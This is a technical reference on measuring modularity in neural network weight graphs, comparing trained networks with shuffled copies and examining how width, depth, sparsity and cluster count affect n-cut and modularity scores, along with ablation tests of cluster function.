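| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

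Dropout lowers the n-cut on all three image datasets. The researchers had reason to expect an increase, because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few others and so should spread its connections more widely.

Training can also leave a network less clusterable than its shuffled copies. Before pruning, each of the ten MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout was less clusterable than all of its shuffles. After pruning, five still were. These MLPs classified only about 42% of test images correctly, so they may be weak evidence about networks that are good at the task.

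Pruning isn't necessary for relative clusterability. Before any pruning, all ten Fashion-MNIST networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles, with or without dropout. The same was true of all ten MNIST networks trained with dropout, but of only one of the ten trained without dropout.

To the three decimals given, every p-value for an individual network in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* equals (10j + 1)/321 for some whole number j (calculated for this reference). This would happen if each network had only 32 different shuffles, each counted ten times. The lowest possible p-value would then be 1/33, or about 0.03, instead of the 0.003 reported. This hardly affects the conclusions about dropout, where the gaps are usually many standard deviations wide, but it weakens the closer comparisons.

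### Sparse and disconnected networks

The strangest result is for MLPs trained with L1 regularization and then pruned. With 12 clusters, they have an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffles average 2.72. Since a lower n-cut indicates stronger modularity, these scores, taken literally, would mean that placing the weights at random produces excellent modules and that training destroys them.

A more plausible explanation is that shuffling breaks the graph into pieces. L1 regularization leaves few large weights, and a network can work only if these form continuous paths from input to output. If only 100 strong connections remain between two layers of 256 neurons, in a trained network they might all run between the same 20 neurons on each side, forming one dense block. Shuffling scatters them, so each neuron has 0.4 of them on average, and most end up in tiny groups with no strong connection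 to anything else (calculated for this reference). Such groups have an n-cut near zero.

Fragments lower the n-cut, so a trained network looks less clusterable than it is when its shuffled copies contain them. The L2 networks that Filan and colleagues retrained because of their near-zero n-cuts had the opposite problem, since fragments in the networks themselves made them look more clusterable than they were. Comparing cluster sizes would reveal both problems.

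### The number of clusters

The result can also depend on the number of clusters, k. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* repeated the test with 2, 7 and 10 clusters. With 7 or 10, the results resembled those for 4, but were stronger for MNIST without dropout, where all ten networks were now more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. With 2, no network trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, while nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were, with or without dropout. The researchers concluded that their findings probably hold for any number of clusters that is not too small.

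The networks' layered structure may explain the failure at k = 2. The inputs and the first hidden layer can form one cluster and all later layers the other, so that only the second weight matrix crosses the boundary. If connections are equally strong on average in every layer, this division has an n-cut of 0.337 (calculated for this reference). The MNIST networks without dropout scored 0.333 and their shuffles 0.330, so spectral clustering seems to have just separated early layers from late ones. Shuffling weights within layers doesn't change the n-cut of that division, so the test can't distinguish a network divided this way from its shuffles.

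The same calculation shows that absolute scores can mislead. With two clusters, a network without structure scores 1, but an MLP can score a third of that merely because it has layers. Shuffled copies have the same layers, an important advantage over a fixed baseline such as k − 1.

Twelve clusters is a small number for a network with many thousands of neurons. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah asked how well networks would divide into hundreds or thousands of clusters.

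### Convolutional networks and ImageNet models

The evidence is weaker for convolutional networks. Most of the small ones that Filan and colleagues trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were not relatively clusterable, nor were most of the VGG networks they trained on CIFAR-10. The exception was VGG with both dropout and pruning, which was reliably more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. The low absolute scores of VGG networks are not evidence of learned modules, because untrained ones also score low.

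Filan and colleagues also tested networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These came from three families of convolutional networks, VGG, ResNet and Inception. Filan and colleagues report that they were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. This is the best evidence that relative clusterability can occur without special training, since nobody had chosen the training methods to produce clusters. The evidence covers only convolutional layers, because the graph leaves out the fully connected ones.

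Shah pointed out that ResNet-50 had one of the highest clusterability scores in the paper, but that the clustering was less stable for such large models, and that a bigger network may simply offer more chances to find a good cut. Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself removes part of this problem, because the copies are the same size, but it doesn't make Z-scores comparable between networks of different sizes.

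The newsletter's summarizer, Zach, was unimpressed by the results for pruned networks because removing connections seems almost by definition to create clusters. One of the paper's researchers replied that some very sparse graphs, known as expander graphs, have no good clusters, though their structure would not suit a neural network. The researcher also noted that the pruned networks were more clusterable than randomly pruned ones. This second argument is stronger because it concerns actual networks, but it applies mainly to the MLPs.

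### Learning, memorization and the choice of data

To test whether training creates clusters whatever the network learns, researchers in the 2020 paper trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks learned nothing, staying at 10% accuracy. Before pruning, their average n-cut at k = 4 was 2.34 without dropout and 2.32 with it, within the range of 2.30 to 2.45 for untrained networks. After pruning, they scored about the same as their shuffles, and none of the 20 networks beat all its shuffles. Training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 20 made little difference, though four of 20 networks then beat all their shuffles.

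The researchers next reduced the set to 3,000 random images, few enough to memorize. The ten networks trained without dropout memorized every label. After pruning, they had an average n-cut of 1.88, the same as on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 2.01 for their shuffles, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles. The ten networks trained with dropout failed to memorize the labels, and only three had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles.

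Clusters therefore seem to accompany successful learning, even when the data has no pattern to learn. But learning alone didn't produce them. Before pruning, the networks that memorized the labels averaged 2.46, slightly worse than untrained networks. The connections left after pruning divided more cleanly than chance only when the network had learned successfully.

If the training data affect how clearly a network's weights cluster, tasks with separate parts should produce clearer clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports a test of this idea on mixed datasets, such as one with five classes from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. Networks trained on this mixture without dropout had an average n-cut of 1.59, well below the 2.00 for MNIST alone and 2.06 for CIFAR-10 alone. But mixing MNIST with simple images of vertical lines gave 1.84, between the scores for MNIST alone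 and lines alone (1.60). The published comparison covers only absolute scores, so it can't show whether a lower n-cut comes from a better arrangement of weights or from a more uneven set of weights.

Filan and colleagues later tried a more direct version, placing two images side by side in each input so that a network could process the halves in parallel. Control networks were trained on pairs of the same thing. MLPs trained on pairs of different images had higher relative clusterability than the controls, but not higher absolute clusterability. In a similar experiment with small convolutional networks, the two images occupied separate input channels, and the networks trained on different images were somewhat more clusterable by both measures. Filan considers the dataset results ambiguous overall and finds that no simple theory predicts them.

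### Other references for comparison

A shuffled copy of a trained network does not preserve which neurons are connected, how many connections each neuron has, or each neuron's degree (its total connection strength). Other reference networks preserve some of these properties, so they can be used to answer narrower questions.

An untrained network shares only its architecture with the trained one. Comparing the two shows whether training and pruning changed the n-cut, but not why, because the weights have also changed.

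Shuffling only the nonzero weights preserves the pattern of connections that survived pruning, so it tests whether the strengths of those connections add to clusterability. On MNIST with dropout, these copies average 1.905, between the trained networks at 1.84 and full shuffles at 2.04. About two thirds of the advantage over full shuffles comes from which connections survived, and about three quarters on Fashion-MNIST with dropout (calculated for this reference). Without dropout, no Fashion-MNIST network beat all its nonzero shuffles, although each beat their average. On MNIST without dropout, the surviving pattern was slightly less clusterable than chance, and only the connection strengths made up for it.

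Neuroscientists often use a third kind of reference, which preserves the number of connections at every node. They make it by swapping the endpoints of pairs of connections, so that connections from a to c and from b to d become connections from a to d and from b to c. According to *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020), this prevents highly connected nodes from inflating the score. But unrestricted swaps give the shuffled brain network too many long-distance connections, which makes it too easy for the real brain to score higher. In an MLP, unrestricted swaps could similarly connect neurons in distant layers, so swaps would have to stay within one weight matrix.

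Swapping connections doesn't necessarily preserve the total strength of a neuron's connections. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of a larva's brain wiring, each weight stays with the neuron that sends the signal, so swapping preserves every neuron's total outgoing weight but changes its total incoming weight.

Rubinov and Sporns (2011), in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, introduced a reference for weighted networks that also approximately preserves each node's strength, the total weight of its connections. In tests on human brain networks, *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) found that a simplified method of matching node strengths gave a correlation of only 0.88 with the original strengths, while a search that rearranged the weights until the strengths fitted reached 0.9998.

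| Reference | Weights in each layer | Connections per neuron | Pattern of connections | Degree of each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | changed | changed if pruned | changed if pruned | changed |
| Full shuffle | same | changed | changed | changed |
| Nonzero shuffle | same | same | same | changed |
| Swaps within layers | same | same | changed | changed in general |
| Swaps with fitted weights | same | same | changed | nearly the same |

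In small image classifiers, some of the difference between a trained network and its shuffled copies may reflect which neurons are in use. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always black, so connections to them are of little use, and the network's surviving connections concentrate on the centre. A full shuffle spreads connections over all 784 pixels. A shuffle that preserves each neuron's degree would remove this part of the difference.

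Researchers still permute whole weight matrices for small networks, as in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025). For transformers, Wang tests each connection against chance before clustering.

Even a comparison with a suitable reference tests only the score, and very different divisions can have almost the same score. Rubinov and Sporns gradually randomized an artificial network of 100 nodes in four modules and counted the distinct divisions whose modularity was within the top 1% of the estimated maximum. They found about one when the modules were clear and the most partway through the randomization. The MLPs here, whose clusters are only weakly separated, may well be in that intermediate range. If so, a network could reliably score better than all its shuffles even though a second run of the clustering algorithm would assign many of its neurons to different clusters.

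## How width, depth and sparsity change the scores

Comparing a network with a shuffled copy of itself can show whether it is more clusterable than chance, because the two are the same size. Comparing networks of different sizes is harder, because the score expected by chance changes with size. This section examines the causes one at a time, in networks simple enough to calculate the scores directly. Derivations and worked examples without a named source were calculated for this report.

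### Width

Take a single dense layer of weights between n neurons and n others, with every weight drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Any clusters in it are accidents. The n-cut can't fall below the sum of the first k eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, and here we can estimate those eigenvalues:

1. Scale the weights to a standard deviation of 1. Their absolute values then have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60.
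2. Every neuron's degree is close to 0.80n. The normalized matrix Ã is therefore roughly the matrix of absolute weights divided by 0.80n.
3. The constant part of this matrix gives a singular value of 1, which corresponds to the eigenvalue 0.
4. The rest is noise with a standard deviation of about 0.755/n. The largest singular value of an n-by-n noise matrix is about 2√n times the standard deviation of its entries, a standard result of random matrix theory. Here that is 1.51/√n.
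5. Every eigenvalue after the first is therefore at least about 1 − 1.51/√n.

The n-cut of a random layer thus has a floor of about

(k − 1)(1 − 1.51/√n).

With 12 clusters, the score would be 11 without any chance structure. Chance groupings can lower it as far as 9.96 at a width of 256, 10.74 at 4,096, and 10.85 at 12,288, the width of GPT-3's residual stream. The largest possible drop therefore shrinks from 9% at the smallest of these widths to 1.4% at the largest.

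The same n-cut is therefore stronger evidence of structure in a wide layer than in a narrow one. Untrained MLPs with a width of 256 score better than 10.5, but at a width of 12,288, no division of a random layer into 12 clusters comes close to that score.

The number 1.51 is twice the ratio of the standard deviation of the edge strengths to their mean, so it depends on how uneven the edges are. In a convolutional network with 3-by-3 kernels, each edge strength is the sum of nine absolute weights, which reduces that ratio by a factor of about three. A layer with 64 channels then has the same floor as an ordinary layer with 576 neurons. Trained weights are often more uneven than Gaussian ones, which lowers the floor.

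### Depth

In a network with many layers, a cluster can be a group of consecutive layers. Only the weights that connect the group to the layers just before and after it cross its boundary.

Suppose a network has L layers of weights, all of the same total strength, and we cut it into k groups of equal volume. Each group has a volume of 2L/k, in units of one layer's strength. A group in the middle loses two layers of weights at its boundaries, which is k/L of its volume, and each group at the ends loses half as much. The n-cut is therefore

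(k − 2) × k/L + 2 × k/2L = k(k − 1)/L.

With 50 layers of weights and 12 clusters, this gives 2.6, although the network has learned nothing.

The same trick works in part for shallower networks. If we group the layers into m blocks and then split the blocks arbitrarily until there are k clusters, each extra split adds 1 to the n-cut of the blocks. The total is k − m + m(m − 1)/L, which is lowest when m is about half of L. In a network with more than 22 layers of weights, the best 12 clusters of this kind are all groups of whole layers.

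This formula predicts the scores of untrained networks well. The measured ranges below come from Filan and colleagues, except the four-cluster range, which comes from *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. The predictions use the actual layer sizes and two blocks for the MLPs, and assume layers of equal strength for the other networks.

| Untrained network | Clusters | Layers of edges | Predicted n-cut | Measured n-cut |
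|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 12 | 2 | 11.0 | 10.90 to 10.95 |
| MLP | 12 | 5 | 10.34 | 10.2 to 10.4 |
| MLP | 4 | 5 | 2.34 | 2.3 to 2.45 |
| VGG for CIFAR-10 | 12 | 12 | 8.5 | 8.45 to 8.63 |

So an untrained VGG scores better than a trained and pruned MLP mainly because it has more layers.

Depth also affects the scores of trained ImageNet models. Filan and colleagues found an n-cut of 7.80 for VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, and 4.13 for ResNet-50, which has 49 in its main sequence. The average for shuffled copies falls slightly more, from 8.21 to 4.19. Whatever lowers ResNet-50's score is therefore still present when its weights are in random positions, so the lower score alone doesn't show that ResNet-50 is more modular.

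The formula predicts about 2.7 for a plain chain as deep as ResNet-50, well below the 4.19 of the shuffled copies, so depth alone doesn't seem to explain their score. Unequal layers and skip connections could each account for some of the difference. If the graph has edges for skip connections, a cut between two layers must also sever the connections that bypass it, which raises the score for dividing the network into groups of layers.

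Filan and colleagues do not say how their graph represents skip connections. Hod and colleagues, an overlapping team, later counted an output that feeds several layers as a separate neuron for each layer, but the only ResNet they tested was ResNet-18. Most skip connections in a ResNet copy values forward without trained weights, so a graph built only from weights might omit them. Without knowing how Filan and colleagues handled these connections, we can't tell how much of ResNet-50's low score comes from depth alone.

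Depth can also hide modules. If 12 modules run side by side through a whole network and each keeps half of its connection strength inside, dividing the network into these modules gives an n-cut of 12 × 0.5 = 6. In the five-layer MLP, this is well below the 10.34 from grouping layers, so spectral clustering should find the modules. In a 50-layer network, grouping layers gives 2.6, so spectral clustering returns groups of layers instead. Shuffling weights within layers barely changes the score of those groups, so the network looks no more clusterable than its shuffled copies. To get a lower n-cut than the layer groups, the modules would have to keep at least 78% of their connection strength inside.

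Clustering each layer separately avoids this problem. Hod and colleagues did so in one version of their method, using only each layer's connections to adjacent layers. The within-cluster fraction C also avoids the problem, but with either method researchers still have to work out which clusters in different layers belong together.

Q rises with depth as well. Guimerà and colleagues show that a chain of S nodes, each linked only to its neighbours, has a modularity of about 1 − 2/√S when divided into √S groups. If each layer is treated as one node, a 50-layer network has a Q of about 0.72. The trained and pruned MLPs, divided into 12 clusters, reach only about 0.18.

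### Sparsity

Removing connections makes chance clusters easier to find. For a random graph with S nodes, in which each pair is linked with probability p, Guimerà and colleagues give an approximate formula for the highest modularity of any division:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/pS)^(2/3).

The quantity pS is the average number of links per node. In large graphs the first factor is close to 1, so chance modularity depends almost entirely on pS. The formula was tested only on sparse graphs, where it agrees well with the best divisions that a computer search found.

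The pruned MLPs have 1,818 neurons and about 40,000 remaining weights, or 44 connections per neuron. For a random graph of this size and density, the formula gives a Q of about 0.12. Shuffled copies of the pruned MLPs have a Q of about 0.15 if their clusters have equal volumes, so the formula is roughly right even though it ignores layers and differences between weights. Without pruning, there would be 440 connections per neuron and the formula would give 0.026, although it may not apply to such a dense graph.

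Pruning has the same effect on n-cut. Filan and colleagues found that it lowered the average n-cut for 12 clusters from 10.29 to 9.34 in the MLPs that learned nothing from random images. Shuffled copies scored 9.33.

Researchers usually describe pruning as a percentage, but the number of connections left per neuron also depends on the width of the layers. Pruning 90% of the weights between two layers of 256 neurons leaves each neuron about 26 connections to the other layer. Between two layers of 12,288 neurons, it leaves about 1,229. Leaving 26 would require pruning 99.8%. When both networks are pruned by the same percentage, chance modularity would be 7 times lower in the wider one by the eigenvalue argument used for width, or 13 times lower if the formula above still holds there.

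### Why maximizing Q merges small modules

Louvain chooses k automatically by maximizing Q, which has a resolution limit that can distort comparisons between networks of different sizes. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) explains why even very clear modules can merge if the network around them is large enough.

Merging two clusters raises Q whenever the edges between them are stronger than expected under the null model, which is V₁V₂/2m for clusters with volumes V₁ and V₂. If the graph grows while the clusters stay the same, this expected strength shrinks towards zero. Eventually even one weak edge between the clusters exceeds it, so merging them raises Q.

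For example, suppose a graph is a ring of identical modules. Each has a volume of 1,000 and is joined to each of its two neighbours by edges with a total strength of 10, so 98% of its connection strength stays inside. With M modules, keeping them separate gives Q = 0.98 − 1/M. Merging them in pairs gives 0.99 − 2/M. Separate modules score higher when M is below 100, and pairs score higher when it is above 100:

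| Modules in the ring | Q, separate | Q, merged in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| 200 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

The modules in the two rings are identical, and only the size of the rest of the graph differs. A larger network may therefore appear to have larger modules only because the algorithm has merged them. Q also rises with the number of modules, from 0.960 to 0.975 here, although no module has become more separate.

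### Many divisions with almost the same score

Even when Q is highest for the right modules, other divisions can score almost as high. In the ring of 50, merging one pair of neighbours lowers Q only from 0.9600 to 0.9596. There are about 28 billion ways to merge neighbouring pairs that don't overlap, and all of them give a Q between 0.95 and 0.96. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2010) describe this problem in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*. The number of near-ties grows exponentially with the number of modules, so the problem is much worse in large networks.

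Near-ties affect the clusters more than the score, so they may be acceptable when comparing only scores. Anyone who wants to study a particular cluster can use the adjusted Rand index to check how well the clusters from two runs agree.

### Twelve clusters at every size

The n-cut has no null model and so no resolution limit of this kind. The researcher sets the scale by choosing k, the number of clusters. With 12 clusters, the average cluster has about 150 neurons in the 1,818-neuron MLP, about 3,000 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small, and about 44,000 in Pythia-6.9B. If modules tend to have a few hundred neurons whatever the size of the network, 12 clusters can't separate them in a language model.

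The n-cut may hardly change as a network grows by adding modules. Suppose a network has a large number of equal modules, each sending a share r of its connection strength to the others, spread evenly. If we group these modules into k = 12 clusters, the n-cut is about 11r, whether the network has 100 modules or 10,000. A low n-cut at k = 12 would then show that modules exist, but not how many there are or how large they are.

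The clusters would also be largely arbitrary. If GPT-2 small consisted of 240 equal modules of about 150 neurons, there would be about 10²³⁹ ways to group them into 12 clusters of 20 modules, all with the same n-cut. Such instability could be one reason why Filan and colleagues needed more random starts for their ImageNet models, though they say only that the likely cause was the size of those networks.

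### Significance is not effect size

Counting how many standard deviations a network's score lies below those of its shuffled copies does not correct for size. Larger networks have more edges, so chance fluctuations average out more. For a fixed division of a random layer of width n, the standard deviation of the share of weight inside clusters is proportional to 1/n. In a layer ten times as wide, the same proportional difference is therefore ten times as many standard deviations.

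The published scores show how misleading this can be. The n-cuts below, and the averages and standard deviations for shuffled copies, come from Filan and colleagues. The last two columns were calculated for this reference.

| Network | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Standard deviations below | Percentage below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned MLP, MNIST | 8.880 | 9.183 ± 0.031 | 10 | 3.3% |
| Pruned MLP with dropout, MNIST | 8.350 | 9.247 ± 0.039 | 23 | 9.7% |
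| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 22 | 5.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 2 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | about 60 | 1.4% |

ResNet-50 has by far the most significant result and the smallest effect. Among the ImageNet models, ResNet-18 has the least significant result and the largest effect. ResNet-50's figure of 60 standard deviations is very rough, because a standard deviation printed as 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015. ResNet-50 could therefore be anywhere from about 40 to 120 standard deviations below its copies.

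Both numbers are therefore worth reporting. Hod and colleagues report both in their tests of what clusters do, where significance and effect size also sometimes support opposite conclusions.

### Rescaling between chance and the maximum

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, rescaled Q so that a random network scores 0 and a perfectly modular one scores 1:

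Qₘ = (Q − Q_random) / (Q_max − Q_random).

For k clusters of equal volume, converting each Q to an n-cut gives

Qₘ = (n-cut of shuffled copies − n-cut of the network) / (n-cut of shuffled copies).

This equals the percentage in the last column above. When clusters have equal volumes, the percentage gap in n-cut and the rescaled Q are the same measure, so the choice between them matters only when the volumes are very unequal.

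The percentage gap largely removes the effect of k. The n-cut of pruned MNIST networks with dropout rises from 1.84 with four clusters to 8.35 with twelve, but the gap barely moves:

| Clusters | Gap without dropout | Gap with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1% | 9.8% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| 12 | 3.3% | 9.7% |

With two clusters, which only separate early layers from late ones, the gap is slightly negative.

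The gap also corrects for the chance effects of width and sparsity, since the shuffled copies share both, but depth can still hide modules. If the best clusters are groups of layers, the network and its copies have nearly the same n-cut, and the gap is close to zero whatever the network has learned. The 1.4% for ResNet-50 might therefore mean that the network has little modular structure, or that 12 clusters are too few to show it.

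A network that has to combine information from all its inputs cannot split into disconnected parts, so its true maximum score is below 1, by an amount that depends on the task. The scale has no lower limit. The pruned MLPs with L1 regularization, whose shuffled copies probably fell into fragments, get a gap of −270%. A gap that far below zero shows that the shuffled copies have failed as a reference, and it shouldn't be used to compare architectures.

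### Adjusting the resolution

Another remedy changes the null model by adding a resolution parameter γ that multiplies the expected edge strength in Q. Values above 1 favour smaller clusters. In the ring example, neighbouring modules merge only when the ring has more than 100γ modules, so they stay separate at any size if γ grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

But a high γ also breaks up large modules. Splitting a cluster with no internal structure into halves raises the adjusted Q if the cluster has more than 1/γ of the graph's volume. γ must be at least 50 to keep 5,000 of the ring's modules apart, and then any module with more than 2% of the volume gets split, even if its neurons are all equally connected. One value of γ works well only if the modules have similar sizes, which we can't assume about a trained network in advance.

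For n-cut, the equivalent is to increase the number of clusters, k, with the size of the network. Hod and colleagues did this to some extent, using 16 clusters for their smaller networks and 32 for ImageNet models. To keep the average cluster at about 150 neurons, GPT-2 small would need about 240 clusters and Pythia-6.9B about 3,500. Networks without structure would then score differently depending on k, so scores would have to be compared as percentage gaps or at least divided by k.

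Using more clusters also reduces the influence of depth. With 12 clusters, grouping the layers of a 50-layer network lowers the n-cut by 76%, from 11 to 2.6. With 240 clusters, it lowers the n-cut by only 5%, from 239 to about 227, because there are far more clusters than layers. Side-by-side modules could then affect the result without being nearly disconnected.

But increasing k in proportion to size assumes that larger networks have more modules, not larger ones, which is part of what researchers want to find out. k also can't increase indefinitely, because when every neuron is its own cluster, the n-cut equals the number of neurons in the trained network and in every shuffled copy. Filan does not expect the MLP results to extend to values of k comparable to the number of neurons, and the tests stop at k = 12. A safer comparison would measure the percentage gap over a wide range of k in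 each network. If one network has the larger gap at every cluster size, the ranking does not depend on guessing how large the modules are.

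## Whether clusters in the weights do separate jobs

A network's clusters may have no particular function even if the network scores better than its shuffled copies at every number of clusters. To find out whether a cluster does a separate job, researchers have to run the network and see what activates the cluster or what goes wrong when they remove it. They have done this mostly in small image classifiers and toy networks, where such tests take little compute.

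### Ablating clusters in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues tested clusters in networks ranging from MNIST classifiers to ImageNet models. For each network, they took these steps:

1. Find clusters by spectral clustering, using either the weight graph or the activity graph.
2. Divide each cluster by layer, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things.
3. Switch off one of the resulting groups by setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero, and measure how far accuracy falls.
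4. Do the same to 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

The random groups are essential because removing any large group of neurons does some damage.

Two numbers summarize the results. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p, where p is a group's percentile among its random groups and a low percentile means unusually heavy damage. Groups chosen at random would average 0.98. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the fall in accuracy from removing the group and μ is the average fall for its random groups. It equals 1 if the two are the same. These are the results for clusters found across the whole network:

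| Network | Fisher, weights | Fisher, activity | Effect, weights | Effect, activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

All ten Fisher statistics are significantly above chance, but the effect measure is above 1 in only two of the five networks with either graph. For a single group, a value of 1.21 would mean about 1.5 times as much damage as from a random group, and a value of 0.68 would mean about half as much (calculated for this reference).

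The two measures can disagree because the logarithm gives most weight to the lowest percentiles. Suppose half the groups each did more damage than any of their 19 random groups, and the other half each did less than any of theirs. The Fisher statistic would be about 1.86 (calculated for this reference), although clustering would have no advantage on average. Clustering therefore finds some unusually important groups, along with many that matter no more than random ones. That is enough for screening, which is the use Hod and colleagues have in mind. It gives weaker support to the claim in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) that image classifiers are often "highly clusterable and locally specialized".

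A group of neurons can also be important without being specialized, because every class may depend on it. Hod and colleagues therefore measured how unevenly the damage fell on different classes, by subtracting the smallest fall in accuracy for any class from the largest. On average, removing a cluster's neurons affected the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did, in all five networks and with every clustering method. In VGG-16, removing the weight-based groups did more damage overall than removing random groups (1.21) but spread it more evenly (0.79), whereas removing groups that specialized in particular classes would spread it less evenly. The groups could still specialize in something that many classes share, such as a texture.

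A third test supports this possibility. Hod and colleagues used an optimizer to create an image that activates a whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image strongly activates all the neurons, they probably respond to related features. Weight-based groups passed this test in the MNIST MLPs and all the VGG networks, but not in the small convolutional networks. The typical advantage was small, with effect measures of at most 1.10. Activity-based groups reached 1.38 in the CIFAR-10 networks, but the test favours them because their clustering already groups neurons that are active together.

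The n-cut is computed on clusters that span several layers, but none of these tests switches off a whole cluster of this kind. The tests also don't show how groups work together.

### Groups of near-copies

A cluster can pass an ablation test because its neurons are copies of one another. Such a cluster does have its own job, but a single neuron could do it. Suppose a layer has 12 neurons that detect three features, with four copies of each detector. Removing all four copies of one detector erases a feature, while removing four random neurons does so only 0.6% of the time (calculated for this reference).

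Dropout encourages neurons to become near-copies of one another. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small MLPs on MNIST with different amounts of dropout and of L1 and L2 regularization, and kept the 249 that were at least 80% accurate. They grouped the 64 neurons in each hidden layer by how similarly they functioned, choosing the groups that maximized Q. Dropout raised Q more than L1 or L2 did, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but neurons within a group had become near-copies, perhaps because a copy preserves information when dropout switches the original off.

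Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout makes weight graphs more clusterable. If so, some of the clearest results for small MLPs reflect redundancy more than clusters doing separate jobs.

Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy doesn't explain all of their results. Activity-based clustering should find copies better than weight-based clustering does, but its groups were not reliably more important. They also tested CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or L2, which should contain fewer copies, and the effect measure for weight-based groups rose from 0.68 to 1.03. However, the published ablation and image test figures for these networks are identical apart from rounding. One set is almost certainly a copying error, so this second argument is hard to rely on.

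The experiments by Lange and colleagues also show that "doing the same job" is ambiguous. Two neurons can be similar because the same inputs drive them, or because they affect the same outputs. Lange and colleagues measured each kind in four ways. The four measures of one kind usually produced similar groups, but groups based on inputs had little in common with groups based on outputs. Clustering a weight graph uses both incoming and outgoing weights, so the clusters mix the two kinds of similarity and may match neither.

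Lange and colleagues did not cluster the weight graph itself. Hod and colleagues clustered both weights and activity and compared how the two sets of clusters performed in tests, but did not compare which neurons they contained.

### How separate two modules have to be

A cluster passes a fairly easy test if removing it does more damage than removing a random group. In their two-digit experiment, Béna and Goodman set a harder test by checking whether each half of a network handled its own digit and not the other. They built the two halves into the network, so there was no risk of a clustering algorithm misidentifying the modules.

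They defined a half's specialization as (M_own − M_other)/(M_own + M_other), where M measures how strongly the half is linked to a digit. They measured M in three ways:

- **Retraining:** how accurately retrained output weights can identify the digit from the half's activity, after it has passed through a bottleneck of five neurons.
- **Correlation:** how similar the half's activity is for two inputs that share the digit.
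- **Weight mask:** how many of the 5% of the network's weights that are most useful for recognizing the digit lie in that half.

If a share p of the possible connections between the halves is present, then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which has a maximum of 0.5. The thresholds look much stricter in terms of Q than in terms of p:

| Connections present between halves | Q | Connections leaving each half | Specialization |
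|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.35 | 15% | little or none |
| 11% | 0.40 | 10% | weight mask starts to rise substantially |
| 1% | 0.49 | 1% | retraining and correlation start to rise |

The 18% and the third column were calculated for this reference. On a scale from 0 (no structure) to 1 (complete separation), the two thresholds are 0.80 and 0.98. The pruned digit classifiers, divided into 12 clusters, score only 0.19, or 0.24 with dropout (calculated for this reference).

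This comparison is rough. Béna and Goodman's Q counts connections but ignores their strength, so halves joined by a few strong connections score as almost completely separate. Their task also required the halves to share only one bit, which they suggest could explain why specialization appeared only at extreme sparsity. Even so, clusters that send most of their connection strength to other clusters are far from the conditions under which the halves specialized.

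Béna and Goodman later looked for other causes of specialization. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialized when one module alone had too few neurons to recognize both digits. Specialization was weaker when one digit helped to predict the other. A weight graph doesn't record how hard the task is or how the inputs are related, so networks with the same Q can differ in how specialized their modules are. Larger networks may specialize less at a given Q if they have spare capacity, though these experiments involved only toy networks.

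Specialization could also change while the network was running, even though the weights, and therefore Q, stayed the same. When the modules had many connections between them, specialization dropped as soon as they began to communicate.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained to reduce the information that two groups of neurons share. Functional specialization developed before structural specialization, so a structural score taken early in training could miss the functional specialization. Conversely, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) argues that training which enforces clusterability fails to give modules meaningful roles.

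### Strong connections that cancel

There is also a theoretical objection to the weight graph. In a graph, edges add up, so two strong edges between a node and a cluster connect them more strongly than one does. But two connections in a neural network can cancel each other if the neurons they come from carry similar signals and the weights have opposite signs.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, detect the same feature and both feed a third neuron, C. Let A = s + a and B = s + b, where s is the shared signal, with a standard deviation of 1, and a and b are independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A and B then have a correlation of 0.99. Now compare two pairs of weights (all figures in this example were calculated for this reference):

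| Weights from A and B | Edge strengths | Input to C | Standard deviation of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1 and 1 | 2s + a + b | 2.0 |
| +1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | a − b | 0.14 |

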